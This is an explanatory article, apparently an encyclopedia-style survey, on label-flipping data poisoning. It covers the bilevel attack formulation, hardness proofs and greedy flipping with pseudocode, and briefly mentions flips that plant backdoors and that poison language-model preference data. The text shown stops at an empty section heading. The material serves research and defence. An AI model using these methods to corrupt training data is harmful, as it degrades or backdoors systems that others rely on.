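# Label-flipping data poisoning under a flip budget: the combinatorial problem and greedy search

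## The attack: changing a limited number of training labels

Label flipping is an attack that changes some of the labels, or recorded answers, in a machine learning model's training data and leaves the rest of the data alone. It is a form of data poisoning, which corrupts the training data rather than the trained model. The attacker can usually change only a small share of the labels and so has to choose which ones. Finding the most harmful set is a hard combinatorial problem, so attacks often use greedy search, which changes one label at a time and picks whichever does the most damage at that step. How far the result falls short of the most harmful set depends on how the changes interact.

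Ordinary users can change the training labels of some systems. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022; first published in 2015) gives the example of spam filters that learn from users' reports, where anyone with an account can mislabel their own mail. People who submit files to some malware detectors are asked to check the verdict, and the detectors then train on their replies. Even a small share of the labels can be a large number. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), a study of image classifiers, the attacker can change 1,500 of 50,000 labels, or 3%, and none of the images.

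### Training, labels and loss

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of several classes. A training algorithm (the learner) builds the classifier from a list of examples. Each example has features, which are numbers that describe the input, and a label, which is the class recorded for it. For a spam filter, the features might count certain words in an e-mail, with the label +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail.

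A linear classifier multiplies each feature by its own weight, adds up the products, and predicts the class from the sign of the total. For features x and weights w, the total is w·x, and the inputs where it equals zero form a flat boundary between the two classes.

Training means finding the weights w with the smallest average loss over the training examples. The loss measures how badly w does on an example. A common choice is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x)), where y is the label. It is zero when the total w·x has the right sign and a size of at least 1, and it grows steadily as the total moves toward the wrong sign and then further in that direction.

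A classifier can reach a low training loss by fitting accidental patterns in its training data, so practitioners test it on examples held out of training. The attacker wants to increase the validation error, which is the fraction of clean held-out examples that the classifier gets wrong.

Much of the literature studies attacks on the support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier. Training an SVM minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights, which keeps a wide margin between the boundary and the examples on either side. With a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, the same training procedure produces curved boundaries, and each prediction becomes a weighted sum over the labels of training examples similar to the input.

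### The problem in symbols

The attacker acts after labelling and before training. The attacker changes at most p labels and no features, and the learner then trains as usual on the resulting data. The number p is the flip budget, and the examples whose labels change are the flip set.

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, describe the flip set by a vector u with one entry per training example: u_i is 1 if the attacker flips label i and 0 otherwise. With m training examples, n validation examples, a loss ℓ and labels of +1 and −1, the problem is

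$$\max_{u \in \{0,1\}^m,\ \sum_i u_i \le p}\ \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell\big(w(u);\, x_j^{\mathrm{val}},\, y_j^{\mathrm{val}}\big)$$

$$\text{where}\quad w(u) \in \arg\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(w;\, x_i,\, (1-2u_i)\,y_i\big).$$

The expression (1 − 2u_i)y_i equals the original label y_i when u_i is 0 and the flipped label −y_i when u_i is 1. The second line describes ordinary training on the altered labels. In the first line, the attacker searches for the set of flips that produces the classifier with the highest loss on correctly labeled validation examples.

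This kind of problem is called bilevel, because one optimisation (the outer problem) depends on the solution of another (the inner problem). The attacker controls only u, and the learner determines the weights, so in general finding the damage from a set of flips requires training a model on the data with those labels flipped.

Suppose a deliberately crude learner ignores the features and always predicts the more common training label, and 70 of 100 validation e-mails are spam. If the training set has three spam and two legitimate e-mails, the learner predicts spam and has a validation error of 30%. Flipping one spam label makes "legitimate" the majority label, so the learner predicts that instead and the error rises to 70%. If the training set had four spam e-mails and one legitimate one, the same flip would not change the predictions. The effect of a flip therefore depends on the whole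 training set, including any other flips in it.

This line of work goes back to *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011), which posed the problem for SVMs and proposed a correction to the kernel as a defence. A year later, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert formulated the bilevel problem with an explicit budget in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*. They attribute its difficulty to a conflict between the two levels, because the learner picks the classifier with low loss while the attacker wants one with high loss. Their attack instead solves an easier problem that chooses the flips jointly.

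Later formulations keep this structure. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) also covers the case where training has several equally good solutions. The choice among them is part of the outer problem, so every tie is settled in the attacker's favour.

### Variants that change the mathematics

Paudice and colleagues require exactly p flips, whereas Xiao, Biggio and colleagues allow at most p. The difference is often harmless, but it can matter when the attacker wants one particular spam message to get through. Relabelling similar spam as legitimate helps the message pass, while relabelling similar legitimate mail as spam makes it more likely to be caught. If the attacker must make exactly p flips and runs out of helpful ones, it has to make harmful ones. Under the "at most" rule, the greatest possible damage never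 falls as p grows, because every smaller set of flips remains available.

Flips may also differ in cost. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert give each label a cost c_i, which can represent effort or risk, and limit the total cost of the flips to a budget C. The most damaging single flip may then be a poor choice, if three other flips with the same total cost do more damage together. In their experiments, though, every flip has a cost of 1, and the later SVM work assumes equal costs from the start.

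Flipping a label when there are two classes means replacing it with the only alternative. With K classes, each example has K − 1 wrong labels, so the vector u no longer describes the attack. Instead, the attacker chooses a new list of labels that differs from the original in a limited number of places. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack this way, and Sabanayagam's group does the same but sets the limit as a fraction of the labels.

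The choice of test points makes a larger difference. An attacker may want errors everywhere or a wrong answer on one input. Sabanayagam and colleagues study both cases by counting the predictions that the attack changes. One of their data sets is a citation network with 20 labelled training nodes. They worked with idealised, infinitely wide graph neural networks, which use the links between nodes as well as each node's features, and let the attacker change up to four of the 20 labels. When the attacker could choose a different set of flips for each test node, no prediction was safe. When one set had to serve for all the test nodes, more than 40% of the predictions survived the worst set, for every graph neural network they plotted. A learner trains once on one set of labels, so the second figure is the better measure of overall damage, but the first matters to someone who fears an attack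 on one specific decision.

For a single test point, it is natural to ask instead for the fewest flips that change its prediction. Mohgaonkar and colleagues take this approach, looking for the largest number of flips at which no possible attack changes the prediction.

Some attackers aim for something other than general error. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* uses flips to plant a backdoor, which is meant to make the classifier err when an input contains a trigger chosen in advance. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) extends the problem to language models that learn from records of which of two answers a person preferred. A flip swaps the preferred and rejected answers, and the attacker tries to steer training to a particular target model, or to within a set tolerance of it.

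The last choice is whether the attacker maximises the error itself or something easier to optimise. The 0-1 error, which counts each prediction as right or wrong, changes only when a test point crosses the decision boundary, not as it moves closer. Average loss changes smoothly enough to guide a search, so most formulations use it as a surrogate objective. However, loss and error can rank flip sets differently. Suppose one flip set moves five validation points, each with a score of 0.1 on the correct side of the boundary, to 0.1 on the wrong side. This raises the summed hinge loss by only 1 but adds five errors. Another flip set moves one already misclassified point from a score of 1 on the wrong side to 9. This raises the summed loss by 8 and adds no errors, so an attacker who maximises loss prefers it.

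Raising the test error helps the attacker only up to a point. On a balanced two-class test set, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert treat an error of 50% as the worst performance, since it is equal to guessing. Some of their simpler attacks pushed the error above 50%. They count this against those attacks, because a user could reverse the answers of a classifier that is wrong most of the time.

### What the attacker knows

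NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A label-flipping attacker can change only a limited number of training labels, but usually has complete knowledge of the system. Paudice and colleagues assume the attacker knows the learning algorithm, its loss function, the training data and the features, and has a separate validation set drawn from the same source as the defender's data.

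They admit that assuming a fully informed attacker is unrealistic, but defend it as a way to study the worst case for systems that must meet some level of assurance. The reasoning is sound for that purpose, because a fully informed attacker can choose any set of flips that a less informed one could. A guarantee against the fully informed attacker therefore also covers the less informed one. A defender who relies on the attacker's ignorance must also be right about what the attacker doesn't know.

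Even if the attacker is assumed to be informed, a measured result is only a lower bound on the worst case. Paudice's group used greedy flipping, which changes one label at a time, on a linear classifier with 100 training examples. When 20% of the labels had changed, the average error was 2.8 times its clean value on breast-cancer records, 6.0 times on handwritten digits and 4.5 times on spam. A better search with the same knowledge might raise the error further, and only an exact solution or a proof could rule that out. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, one attacker has the defender's own scoring code but does not redo the rest of its optimisation to stay hidden. The paper reports the outcome as a lower bound on what an attacker who knows the defence could achieve.

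The attacker can also do without some of the assumed knowledge. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues need no separate validation set, because they score the corrupted classifier on the training examples with their original labels. However, this measures damage on the inputs the learner trained on, and damage on new inputs may differ.

### How it differs from random noise and from other poisoning

In other poisoning attacks, the attacker can add training points or alter the features of existing ones. For example, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov inject specially crafted points in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. Such an attacker may adjust feature values by small amounts, following a gradient toward greater damage. A label-flipping attacker cannot do this, because the defender has already collected the inputs and each two-class label is either flipped or not, so the attacker can only choose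 which labels to flip.

Random flipping is the natural baseline because it uses the same flip budget without selecting which labels to flip. It represents careless labelling, and the gap between its effect and an attack's measures how much the selection adds. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert compared the two on artificial two-dimensional data, flipping 20 of the 100 training labels. The classes followed either a straight-line or a parabolic pattern, and the SVM was either linear or used a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which allows curved boundaries.

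| Pattern and classifier | Error, no flips | Error, 20 random flips | Error, 20 chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, linear SVM | 1.8% | 1.9% | 21.8% |
| Straight line, RBF kernel | 3.2% | 4.0% | 32.4% |
| Parabola, linear SVM | 23.5% | 28.8% | 48.0% |
| Parabola, RBF kernel | 5.1% | 9.4% | 40.8% |

In the first row, random noise barely raises the error, while chosen flips multiply it twelvefold. Random flips tend to pull the boundary in different directions and cancel out, whereas an attacker chooses flips that pull it the same way. A defence built for random noise may therefore not stop chosen flips. When the same three researchers tested their attack on the kernel correction from *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, the corrected SVM held up against random noise, but chosen flips still degraded it badly.

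The attack does not always beat random flipping. On ten real data sets, they also measured what share of the labels must change before the error reaches 50%, averaging over 60 repetitions. With 200 training examples and an RBF kernel, random flipping needed 38.7% of the labels on gisette, a handwriting benchmark, while the attack needed 17.8%. But for a linear SVM on dna, a benchmark of gene sequences, the attack needed slightly more flips than random flipping, 44.2% of the labels compared with 42.5%.

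## Why every possible set of flips cannot be tried

An attack that does worse than random flipping, as the one on the dna dataset did, must have missed better flip sets. An exhaustive search would find the best set by training a classifier on the data with each possible set of flips within the budget, then keeping the set that gives the highest validation error. But there are far too many flip sets to do this on any but the smallest problems.

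### Counting the flip sets

With n training labels, there are C(n, j) = n!/(j!(n − j)!) ways to choose which j of them to flip, and with K classes there are (K − 1)^j ways to relabel the chosen ones. A budget of p therefore allows

$$\sum_{j=0}^{p}\binom{n}{j}(K-1)^j$$

flip sets, including the empty one. With two classes, the factor (K − 1)^j is 1 and only the choice of examples matters. Most of the total then usually comes from the sets that spend the whole budget:

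| Training labels | Labels flipped | Number of flip sets of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ |
| 300 | 20 | 7.5 × 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 50 | 9.5 × 10⁸⁴ |

Including sets with fewer flips adds about a third to the first count and less than a tenth to the other two. A computer that trained and tested a million classifiers per second would need about 17 million years for the first row. With ten classes instead of two, the count in the first row grows to 6.5 × 10³⁹.

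How fast the count rises with n depends on whether the budget p stays fixed or grows with n. If p stays fixed, C(n, p) grows roughly like n^p, which is polynomial in n. Trying every flip of one label takes n training runs. Trying every pair among 50,000 labels takes about 1.25 billion, so exhaustive search requires a lot of computation even with a budget of two flips.

If the budget is instead a fixed fraction a of the labels, the growth is exponential:

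$$\binom{n}{an}\approx 2^{\,nH(a)},\qquad H(a)=-a\log_2 a-(1-a)\log_2(1-a).$$

H(a) is the binary entropy, which rises from 0 at a = 0 to 1 at a = 1/2. For 100 labels and a = 0.2, the approximation gives 5.4 × 10²¹, ten times the true count, because it leaves out a factor that grows only like the square root of n. Since H(0.2) is about 0.72, each additional training example multiplies the number of flip sets by about 1.65, as long as the attacker's share stays at 20%.

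Researchers usually state budgets as a share of the labels, so the exponential case is the one that matters in practice. The attack on image classifiers changes 1,500 of 50,000 labels, and the number of ways to choose those labels has more than 2,900 digits.

### Two attempts at exhaustive search

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tried to find the true optimum by checking every way of flipping 20 labels out of 300 (the second row of the table). They stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation because it was making so little progress. Even at a million SVMs per second, it would have covered less than one part in 10¹⁸ of the sets in that month. Their attack takes about three seconds on a training set of 300. They call its flips near-optimal without having an optimum to compare them with.

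An exhaustive search can finish if the problem is tiny. In *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) ran one on graph neural networks (GNNs). They reduced the citation network Cora-ML to 93 nodes in three classes, with 19 training labels, and allowed one flip. Each label has two wrong values, so there are 38 possible flips. Averaged over ten splits of the nodes into training, validation and test sets, the worst flip lowered a standard GNN's accuracy from 81.27% to 64.36%, which is about nine more errors on the 55 test nodes.

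This is a large effect for one label, although one label is more than 5% of the training set. The attacker in this formulation knows the true test labels and picks the flip that does the most damage on those nodes, so the figure is a worst case for those nodes and may overstate the damage on others. A search with a budget of one also can't show how flips combine, because it never tests two together. Even a budget of four would have meant about 70,000 flip sets per split.

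### Many flip sets can still make an easy problem

A problem with many candidate solutions can still be easy to solve. Consider the 1-nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest training point. With two classes, each validation prediction depends on exactly one training label. Flipping that label turns every correct prediction that depends on it into an error, and every error into a correct prediction. Each flip therefore changes the error count by a fixed amount, whatever else the attacker flips. The attacker can find the best set of flips without trying every set by calculating this amount for each label, sorting the labels, and flipping the p highest, leaving out any that would lower the error.

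Sorting works here because every flip uses the same amount of the budget and the contributions add. If flips use different amounts, choosing the best set becomes the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity. That problem is NP-hard in general, though dynamic programming solves it quickly when the amounts are small whole numbers.

When all flips cost the same, the difficulty must come from interactions between them. Interactions alone don't prove that the problem is hard, because some problems with interactions can be solved quickly. A proof of hardness must therefore specify the learner.

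### A hardness proof for three nearest neighbours

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is "yes". A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving every problem in NP. "Fast" and "quickly" here mean that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the input. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

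The usual way to prove that a problem is hard is a reduction, which rewrites a known hard problem as a case of the new one. The known problem here is vertex cover. A graph consists of vertices, some joined in pairs by edges, and the problem is to decide whether some p vertices together touch every edge.

The learner is the 3-nearest-neighbour rule, which takes a majority vote among the three training points closest to an input. It stores the training data and does no optimisation. We build a data set from a given graph with N vertices and M edges.

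- Each vertex i becomes a training point e_i with the label +. It has a 1 on its own axis and 0 everywhere else.
- Each edge ij becomes a validation point of true class +, halfway between e_i and e_j.
- Each edge also gets a training point with the label −. It starts from the edge's validation point and moves a distance of 0.7 along an axis that no other point uses.

The proof depends on which training points are closest to the validation point of edge ij:

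| Training point | Squared distance | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The edge's own − point | 0.49 | 0.700 |
| e_i and e_j | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.707 |
| The − point of another edge that shares a vertex | 0.50 + 0.49 = 0.99 | 0.995 |
| The − point of an edge that shares no vertex | 1.00 + 0.49 = 1.49 | 1.221 |
| The point of any other vertex | 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.50 | 1.225 |

The three neighbours are therefore e_i, e_j and the edge's own − point. Their votes are +, + and −, so the clean classifier gets every validation point right. If the attacker flips either e_i or e_j, the vote becomes two to one for − and the prediction is wrong. Flipping both still causes only one error. Flipping the − point to + adds a vote for the correct label, so the attacker has no reason to do it.

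The number of errors is thus the number of edges that touch at least one flipped vertex. Finding the best p flips means finding the p vertices that touch the most edges, a form of the maximum coverage problem. Anyone who could find the best p flips quickly could also solve vertex cover quickly, by checking whether those flips cause M errors. The data set has only N + M training points with N + M coordinates each, so building it is quick. Label flipping against the 3-nearest-neighbour rule is therefore NP-hard.

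A ring of four vertices shows how flips interact. Each vertex touches two edges, so flipping any one vertex causes two errors, and ranking the vertices by individual damage gives a four-way tie. But flipping two opposite vertices causes four errors, while flipping two neighbouring vertices causes only three because they share an edge.

Attacking a single validation point would be easy, because the attacker could count the votes among its neighbours. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2020) uses the same idea to prove that a prediction survives as long as the attacker poisons fewer examples than half the winning label's lead. But it is hard to choose one set of flips for many validation points with overlapping neighbours.

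### The same proof for a kernel SVM

A small change extends the proof to a kind of SVM. Take an SVM without a constant term, and make its penalty on large weights so strong that every training example counts equally. The sign of its prediction for an input x is then the sign of

$$\sum_i y_i\,k(x_i,x),\qquad k(x_i,x)=e^{-\gamma\lVert x_i-x\rVert^2},$$

where k is the RBF kernel and γ controls how quickly a training point's influence fades with distance. Each training point casts a vote weighted by how close it is.

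Each edge now gets two axes of its own, and its − point moves 0.5 along each. The squared distance from that point to the validation point is then exactly 0.5, so the three nearest training points have equal votes. All other training points are at a squared distance of at least 1. With γ = 2 ln(N + M), their combined votes weigh less than one near vote. The SVM therefore makes the same predictions as the three-way majority, whatever the attacker flips, so finding the best p flips against it is also NP-hard.

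For this SVM, the difficulty depends on the attacker's goal. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that an attacker can change a single prediction with the fewest possible flips by flipping the labels with the largest contributions first and stopping when the prediction changes. Sorting also works for maximising average hinge loss over all the validation points if the penalty is strong enough to keep every score between −1 and 1. The hinge loss is linear in that range, so each flip adds a fixed amount. The problem becomes hard when the attacker wants to maximise the number of errors over many points, because lowering the score of an already misclassified point further doesn't add another error.

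### The argument from bilevel problems

Papers on label flipping usually rely on a shorter argument. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert point out that even the simplest linear bilevel problems are NP-hard. Lingam and colleagues call the bilevel problem NP-hard in general. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues describe flipping labels against an SVM as an NP-hard subset selection problem, then turn to approximate methods. Paudice and colleagues call the problem intractable because solving it requires searching all subsets of p examples.

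That last reason is about the number of sets, and the 1-nearest-neighbour rule has just as many. The appeal to bilevel problems shows only that no fast method can solve every bilevel problem, if the usual belief about NP-hard problems is right. Label flipping against one particular learner is a small part of that class and could be easy. Integer programming, which optimises over whole-number choices, is also NP-hard in general, yet sorting a list is easy and can be written as an integer program. To prove hardness for a learner, one has to express a known hard problem as label flipping against it, as the graph construction does.

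In one attack, for example, Lingam and colleagues replace the graph network with a linear model that they fit by least squares with a penalty on large weights. The model's weights come from a formula that is linear in the training labels, and the attacker tries to lower the model's total score for the correct classes. This is still a bilevel problem, but each changed label contributes a fixed amount to the score, and they prove that an ordinary linear programming solver finds the best flips exactly. The proof covers only the linear model and doesn't settle whether the graph network itself is hard to attack optimally.

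### Other hardness results

In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who flips training labels so that one test point receives a chosen label. The attacker knows only that the learner will produce some linear classifier. They ask for the fewest flips after which at least one linear classifier fits all the training labels and gives the test point the chosen label. They prove that deciding whether fewer than κ flips are enough is NP-complete, which means that it is NP-hard and in NP.

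Their proof also starts from vertex cover. Each vertex becomes a − training point with its own feature, and each edge becomes a + training point with the features of both its vertices and one extra feature. The test point has only the extra feature, and the attacker wants it classified as −, so the weight of the extra feature must be negative. For an edge's point to stay +, at least one of its vertices must then have a positive weight, which makes that vertex's own point + and requires flipping its label. An attack with the fewest flips therefore corresponds to a smallest vertex cover.

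As printed, the proof works only for classifiers without a constant term, although the paper allows one. A classifier with a weight of 0.9 on every feature and a constant of −1 gives the test point the label the attacker wants and fits all the training labels without any flips. A simple fix is to add κ copies of the all-zero point with the label +, which rules out negative constants within the budget. The rest of the proof then holds.

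A larger limitation is that the theorem concerns what some linear classifier could do, while a real training algorithm picks one classifier, which may not be the one the attacker needs. Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels their method had found for each test point, then trained a linear classifier on the altered data. On average, the test point received the desired label almost every time on a data set of tweets, but only 33% of the time on census records and 17% on handwritten digits. The learner can also be easier to fool than their definition suggests, because it doesn't have to fit every training label. So their theorem doesn't settle how hard it is to find the best flips against a standard linear SVM.

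In *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors*, Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld (2023) study an attacker who inserts new training points with freely chosen features, rather than flipping labels. They prove that finding the best attack is NP-hard even for the 1-nearest-neighbour rule and a single inserted point. The 2022 version of the paper extends the proof to any fixed number of inserted points and any odd number of neighbours.

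Each input that the attacker wants to change is surrounded by a ball, and a new point placed inside that ball would become the input's closest neighbour. The attacker looks for the spot inside the most balls. This is hard in a space with many dimensions because balls can overlap in pairs without all sharing a common point. Vartanian and colleagues use that fact to encode the search for a graph's largest set of vertices with no edge between any two as a search for such a spot.

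This difficulty does not carry over to label flips. Someone who may flip only one label has n choices, and sorting finds the best flips against the 1-nearest-neighbour rule, whatever the budget. With three neighbours, label flipping becomes hard too, but for a different reason. One label now affects many votes, and its effect on each vote depends on the other two labels.

### What NP-hardness does and does not imply

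NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no method is fast on every data set, but one could still be fast on most real ones. The graph construction needs a separate dimension for every vertex and edge, and real data may have structure that makes the problem much easier. The hardness result also requires the budget p to grow with the data, because for any fixed p the number of flip sets is only polynomial in the number of labels. An exact method doesn't have to try every set individually, since integer programming can rule out many at once.

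A fast method may still come close to the optimum even when finding the exact optimum is hard. For maximum coverage, greedy selection is guaranteed to come within a known factor of the optimum. *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* (2023) treats nearly the same problem as the proof above, flipping at most a given number of labels to change as many nearest-neighbour predictions as possible, and gives an approximation algorithm with a provable guarantee.

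The difficulty of finding the best attack gives a defender little protection. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) proves a result about an attacker who replaces training examples with other, correctly labelled ones. If training already has some fixed chance of producing a classifier with more than a given error, a polynomial-time attacker can make that outcome very likely by replacing roughly the square root of the number of examples. The theorem doesn't cover label flips, but it shows that an attack can be fast and very damaging without being optimal.

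Hardness does matter for checking an attack, because no known method can quickly prove in every case that no better flip set exists. The gap between the number of flips found and the number proved necessary can be wide. In Gupta and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, changing an average of about 11 of the 1,404 labels per test point was enough for some linear classifier to give the label the attacker wanted. The number of changes they could prove necessary averaged only 0.03.

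## Greedy flipping with retraining after every flip

Greedy flipping replaces the search over whole flip sets with a series of much smaller searches, each for a single flip. Starting from the clean training set, Paudice and colleagues flip one label, train a classifier, record its average loss on the validation set, and restore the label. After doing this for every label, they permanently flip the one that gave the highest loss. They then repeat the process with the remaining labels, keeping all earlier flips in place, until they have flipped p labels.

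```
F = empty set
repeat p times:
    for each label i not in F:
        flip label i and all labels in F
        train a classifier on the altered data
        score[i] = its average validation loss
    add the label with the highest score to F
return F
```

Retraining in every round lets the attack account for earlier flips. In the four-vertex ring from the hardness proof, all four vertices tie in the first round, but the second round selects the vertex opposite the first one flipped, so greedy flipping finds the best pair. It is not guaranteed to find the best set in general. Paudice's group describe their attack as "optimal" in the abstract, but in the body of the paper they call it a heuristic whose result may be suboptimal.

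### The number of training runs

With n training labels, the first round takes n training runs, the second n − 1, and the last n − p + 1. The total is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{p}(n-k+1)=pn-\frac{p(p-1)}{2}.$$

Greedy search takes 1,810 training runs to choose 20 flips among 100 labels and 5,810 to choose 20 among 300, compared with more than 10²⁰ and 10³⁰ for an exhaustive search. The runs within a round are independent, so they can run in parallel, but the rounds have to happen in order.

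The amount of computation still rises steeply with the size of the data. If the attacker can flip 20% of the labels, the search takes about 0.18n² training runs. Each run also takes longer on more data, usually in proportion to n, so ten times as many labels means about a thousand times as much computation. With K classes, the search takes K − 1 times as many runs as with two. For the ten-class image data in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, choosing 1,500 flips among 50,000 labels this way would take about 665 million training runs, and each run in that paper makes 200 passes through the data.

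One defence retrains the classifier to measure how each training example affects its performance, then discards the harmful examples. Greedy flipping does a similar computation p times. Earlier in 2018, in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, the same researchers (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues) had called this defence computationally very expensive and noted that it can be impractical even on a subset of the examples.

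### Ways to make it cheaper

Each trial changes only one label relative to the previous round's classifier, so training can begin from that classifier's weights. This is called a warm start. For a linear classifier with the hinge loss and a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² on large weights, flipping label i moves the best weights from w to some w′ with

$$\lVert w'-w\rVert\le\frac{2\lVert x_i\rVert}{\lambda n}.$$

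On a large training set, the new solution is therefore close to the old one. The penalty also guarantees a unique solution, so a warm start reaches the same classifier sooner.

Neural networks have no such guarantee. A network that starts from the old weights may keep some of what it learned from the clean labels, while the defender will train from scratch on the altered ones. An attack's reported damage should therefore come from a network trained from scratch with the final flips in place, even if the search used warm starts.

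The search can also try only a random sample of the candidates in each round. With 60 random candidates, the chance that at least one is among the most harmful 5% is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, however many candidates there are. For the image data, this would cut the number of runs from 665 million to 90,000. Sampling works almost as well as trying every candidate if thousands of flips are nearly as harmful as the best one, but if only a handful stand out, the sample will usually miss them.

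Random search can also draw whole flip sets. *Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System* (2022) starts with exhaustive search, then replaces it with a search that relabels p random examples at a time, trains a classifier on the result, and repeats until a stopping rule is met. Each set requires only one training run. In the 1,810 runs that greedy flipping uses to build a single set of 20 flips, random search could test 1,810 sets of that size, but the effects of random flips tend to cancel out.

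*Adversarial Poisoning Attacks and Defense for General Multi-Class Models* (Tavallali, Behzadan and colleagues, 2021) also avoids training a new model for every candidate because that takes too much computation. Its attack divides the training data into clusters and flips just over half the labels in a cluster to change its majority label, starting with the clusters that need the fewest flips. Once the clusters are fitted, the attack needs only about one pass through the data. Other attacks still choose one label at a time but replace retraining with a score that takes less computation. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) does this at each step of the learner's training.

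### When random variation hides the gains

Many training algorithms use random starting weights or process the examples in a random order, so two runs on the same data can give different classifiers. Greedy flipping compares classifiers whose training data differ by one label, and the random variation between runs can be larger than the effect of flipping that label.

In the image experiments in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, the 1,500 flips lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 92.57% to 89.47%, an average of 0.002 percentage points per flip. Across three runs on identical labels, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.35 points, about 170 times as much. Those flips were meant to plant a backdoor, and flips chosen to raise the general error might each do more damage, but they would have to do far more before an attacker could reliably tell them apart with only one run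 for each.

Choosing the highest of many noisy scores also makes the attack look better than it is. If 100 candidate flips were equally harmful and their scores differed only by normally distributed noise, the top score would be about 2.5 standard deviations too high on average. The attack would then be choosing flips at random, even though its scores would suggest steady progress.

Averaging several runs per candidate reduces the noise, but halving it takes four times as many runs. Giving every trial in a round the same starting weights and the same order of examples takes less computation and removes much of the noise for a simple model. For a linear classifier with the hinge loss, a precise solver can remove nearly all of it, because the training problem is convex and the solver can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

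### Loss, error and ties

Paudice's group say they choose the flip that maximises the validation error, but their pseudocode scores flips by average loss. The difference matters most on small validation sets. With 100 validation points, the error can change only in steps of one percentage point, and many single flips change no prediction. Scoring by error would therefore leave many candidates tied in the first round, while average loss separates them. Because loss and error can rank flips differently, an attack could also rank by error and use loss only to break ties.

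Any remaining ties need a rule too. A program that takes the first of the tied labels follows the order of the data file, so if the file lists all the spam first, the attack will tend to flip spam. A random choice avoids this bias, but two runs of the attack can then end with different flip sets, because the first choice affects every later one.

### Overfitting to the validation set

The attack chooses the flips that do the most damage on one validation set, and some of that damage is specific to those points. If a classifier's true error is 20%, its measured error on 100 random points has a standard deviation of four percentage points. Over 1,810 trials, some flips will look harmful partly by luck. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples* raises a similar concern about the retraining-based defence, which can overfit when there are few examples compared with the number of features.

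Measuring the final damage on separate test data, as Paudice's group did, keeps this luck out of the reported figure. But the attack has still used part of its budget on flips that do less harm on new inputs, so a defender who uses greedy flipping to estimate the worst case would underestimate it. A larger validation set helps with little extra computation, since it requires more predictions but no extra training runs.

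### Stopping early

The published algorithm must make exactly p flips, so in each round it takes the highest-scoring candidate without checking whether its score exceeds the current loss.

An attacker who may make at most p flips can stop when every remaining flip would reduce the damage. Finishing all p rounds and returning the set from the round with the highest loss is safer, because a flip that reduces the damage now may make a later flip more effective. The extra rounds require more training runs but can't make the result worse on the validation set.

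A single run also gives the greedy flip set for every smaller budget. If training and tie-breaking are deterministic, the first 10 flips of a 20-flip attack are the ones a 10-flip attack would choose. A researcher can therefore plot damage against budget by running the attack once, at the largest budget.

### The 2018 experiments

Paudice's group tested the attack on a linear classifier with the hinge loss, trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps using a few examples at a time. They used a learning rate of 0.01 and 100 passes through the data. They randomly split each of three data sets ten times, with 100 points for training, 100 for validation and the rest for testing.

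| Data set | Features | Test points per split | Average error after 20 flips, as a multiple of the error without flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| BreastCancer | 30 | 369 | 2.8 |
| MNIST, handwritten 1 against 7 | 784 | 12,807 | 6.0 |
| Spambase | 54 | 3,900 | 4.5 |

These effects are large, but a multiple can be hard to interpret without the baseline. A sixfold increase could mean a rise from 1% to 6% or from 8% to 48%.

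Paudice's group did not compare the attack with the best flip set, or even with random flips. Finding the best set of 20 was infeasible, but they could have checked the attack at a budget of two flips. There are 4,950 ways to flip two of 100 labels, so an exhaustive search would have taken less than three times as many training runs as the 20-flip attack.

The training sets were also very small. The MNIST task had 784 features and only 100 training points, so a linear classifier could usually fit any labels, including the flipped ones. With more data, the correct labels constrain the classifier more.

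Some of the same researchers later found similar evidence in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues, 2019). They poisoned 20% of the training data for a classifier of handwritten digits, and the gap between the poisoned and the clean classifier narrowed as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 points. Their attack inserted artificial images and left existing labels alone, so the result is only suggestive for label flips, but it is still a good reason not to apply the 2018 multiples to large data sets.

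### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

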